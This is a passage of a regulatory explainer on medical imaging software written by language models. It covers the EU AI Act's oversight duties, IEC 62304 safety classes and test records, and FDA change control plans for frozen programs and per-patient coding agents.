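Research on stored scans generally falls outside the Regulation if the results don't affect care, while trials on patients have their own rules. The EU's AI Act also excludes AI systems that exist solely for scientific research.

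The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems used in patient care. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, so most marketed imaging AI would qualify. A hospital's exempt tool doesn't need this assessment and, on a plain reading, isn't high-risk under this rule.

Article 14 of the Act requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although the experiments on radiologists suggest that awareness may not be enough to prevent it. Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every result, but a program that reports only a volume would be hard to reconcile with the duty to make its output interpretable.

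These duties don't apply yet, although Rule 11 and the in-house conditions do. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage, they now start on 2 December 2027. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

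### IEC 62304 and a log of passed tests

IEC 62304 is a voluntary international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. Manufacturers commonly use it in the United States and the EU to show that they developed their software properly. AutoMedImg uses some of its conventions, but that alone doesn't make it compliant.

Under the standard, the manufacturer first assigns the software a safety class. Software is in class A if it can't create an unacceptable risk, class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. When choosing the class, the manufacturer must assume the software will fail, so a long record of passed tests can't lower the class.

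Safeguards outside the software can lower its class. For example, a wrong tumour volume could lead a doctor to continue a failing treatment, which would normally put the software in class C. The manufacturer may be able to justify a lower class if a radiologist independently measures every lesion first. If the hospital later stops those measurements, the justification no longer holds and the software needs stricter development records.

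In every class, the manufacturer has to write down what the software must do and test it against those requirements. Classes B and C add a documented architecture and tests of how the parts work together, and class C adds a detailed design. A log of passed tests covers only part of this:

| IEC 62304 requirement | What a log of passed generated tests provides |
|---|---|
| Safety class based on possible harm | Nothing |
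| Written requirements, linked to tests | The tests, but not whether they cover every requirement |
| Verification, including a check that the tests are suitable | The results, but not whether the expected answers are right |
| List of third-party software, with versions and known faults | At most, the versions used |
| Approval and re-verification of each change | That a later version passed, but not who approved it or why |

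The standard allows a model to generate tests, but the manufacturer has to check that they're suitable. For example, the test `assert volume_ml(mask) == 0.125` passes because it assumes 1 mm voxels. A proper requirement might read, "Calculate volume from the mask and its physical spacing, and stop if the spacing is missing." A reviewer who compared the test with this requirement would see that the test never supplies a spacing.

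The standard classifies third-party libraries such as NumPy and SimpleITK as software of unknown provenance. The manufacturer must state what it needs from each library, record the version, and review published faults where these could contribute to harm. Generated code doesn't clearly fit this category, because the model writes it specifically for the device. It might fit if it came from an old chat and nobody kept records of its development. The text as amended in 2015 predates coding agents and doesn't settle the question.

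For classes B and C, the manufacturer must also control development tools and settings that could affect the software. These plausibly include the language model's version and the instructions given to it. If the model's developer withdraws that version, the manufacturer may be unable to regenerate the same program, so it needs to preserve the code itself.

Full compliance with IEC 62304 isn't enough to release a device, because the standard doesn't cover final validation, which tests whether the finished device meets its users' needs.

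### Planned changes to an authorised device

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for such changes in advance. FDA published the current edition of its guidance on these plans on 18 August 2025.

 

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

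Suppose a company sells a frozen program that outlines liver tumours with a neural network and wants to retrain the network on scans from a new scanner. The plan would describe the retraining and might require a mean Dice of at least 0.80 on patients from hospitals that supplied no training scans. It would also assess risks such as worse results on older scanners. If the retrained network passes, the company can release it without another submission.

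If the company releases the network with a score of 0.75, it has departed from the plan. According to the December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance, this would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency could seek to seize it or stop its sale.

The plan can authorise only some improvements. According to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025), which discusses the same edition, FDA recommends including a limited number of changes in the plan, each specific enough to test. The current edition also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

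The guidance applies to device software that "implements an AI model". A program that only counts voxels and multiplies the count by the volume of one voxel doesn't implement one, even if a language model wrote the program. The statute also allows change plans for other devices, but this guidance wasn't designed for them.

### A frozen program and new code for each patient

A frozen program fits the existing rules fairly well because the manufacturer can identify one version, test it, submit the evidence and control later changes. The US and EU rules described here don't forbid a language model from writing the code. The manufacturer, or the hospital under the EU exemption, is responsible for showing that the program is safe.

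A more basic question for an agent that writes new code for each patient is whether the device is the program or the agent. If each program is a separate device or a significant change to one, 500 patients could require 500 rounds of verification and perhaps 500 submissions, which would be unworkable for any manufacturer.

The more practical reading is that the device is the whole system, including the language model, its instructions, its tools and its checks. Each program is then an intermediate result, like a mask. The manufacturer would test the system on many patients and report how often its measurements were right. The device would also clearly implement an AI model, so FDA's guidance on change plans would apply.

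That guidance offers some support for changes that differ between patients. According to Healthcare Dive, a plan should state whether the manufacturer will make the same changes to every device or vary them by clinical site or patient. But if an agent can write any code, the manufacturer has no limited list of changes to put in a plan. A phantom test before each run would help, though FDA hasn't said whether it would be enough.

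EU law also requires repeatable performance, but an agent that analyses the same scan twice may write two different programs and report two different volumes. The manufacturer could set a limit on that variation and test whether the agent stays within it, although the Regulation gives no figure for an acceptable difference.

A manufacturer could avoid much of this uncertainty by restricting the agent to fixed tools, as *LesionAgent* does. The manufacturer could then verify each measurement tool once under IEC 62304 and separately test whether the agent chooses the right tool.

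US law leaves some room to study a less restricted agent. The U.S. Code lets FDA take account of the need to change a device during a trial. A sponsor can make some changes without fresh approval if they respond to what the trial has found and don't significantly alter the design, but it must notify FDA within five days. It is an open question whether a new program for the next patient significantly alters the design, so a sponsor would do well to ask FDA before the trial starts.

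The AI Act has a similar gap for frozen programs. Its introduction says the definition of AI shouldn't cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". If a language model wrote a fixed volume formula, the rule wasn't defined solely by people, even though the formula looks like ordinary software. The Act doesn't address this case directly, but the more sensible reading is that the formula isn't an AI system, because it doesn't infer anything when it runs.

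None of the FDA guidance described here gives specific rules for device code written by a language model. The December 2024 guidance recommends that labels disclose machine learning in devices with an authorised change plan. That disclosure covers the device's own model, but not who or what wrote the rest of its code. FDA is preparing separate guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life. A February 2026 copy of the agency's agenda still listed the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority planned documents.
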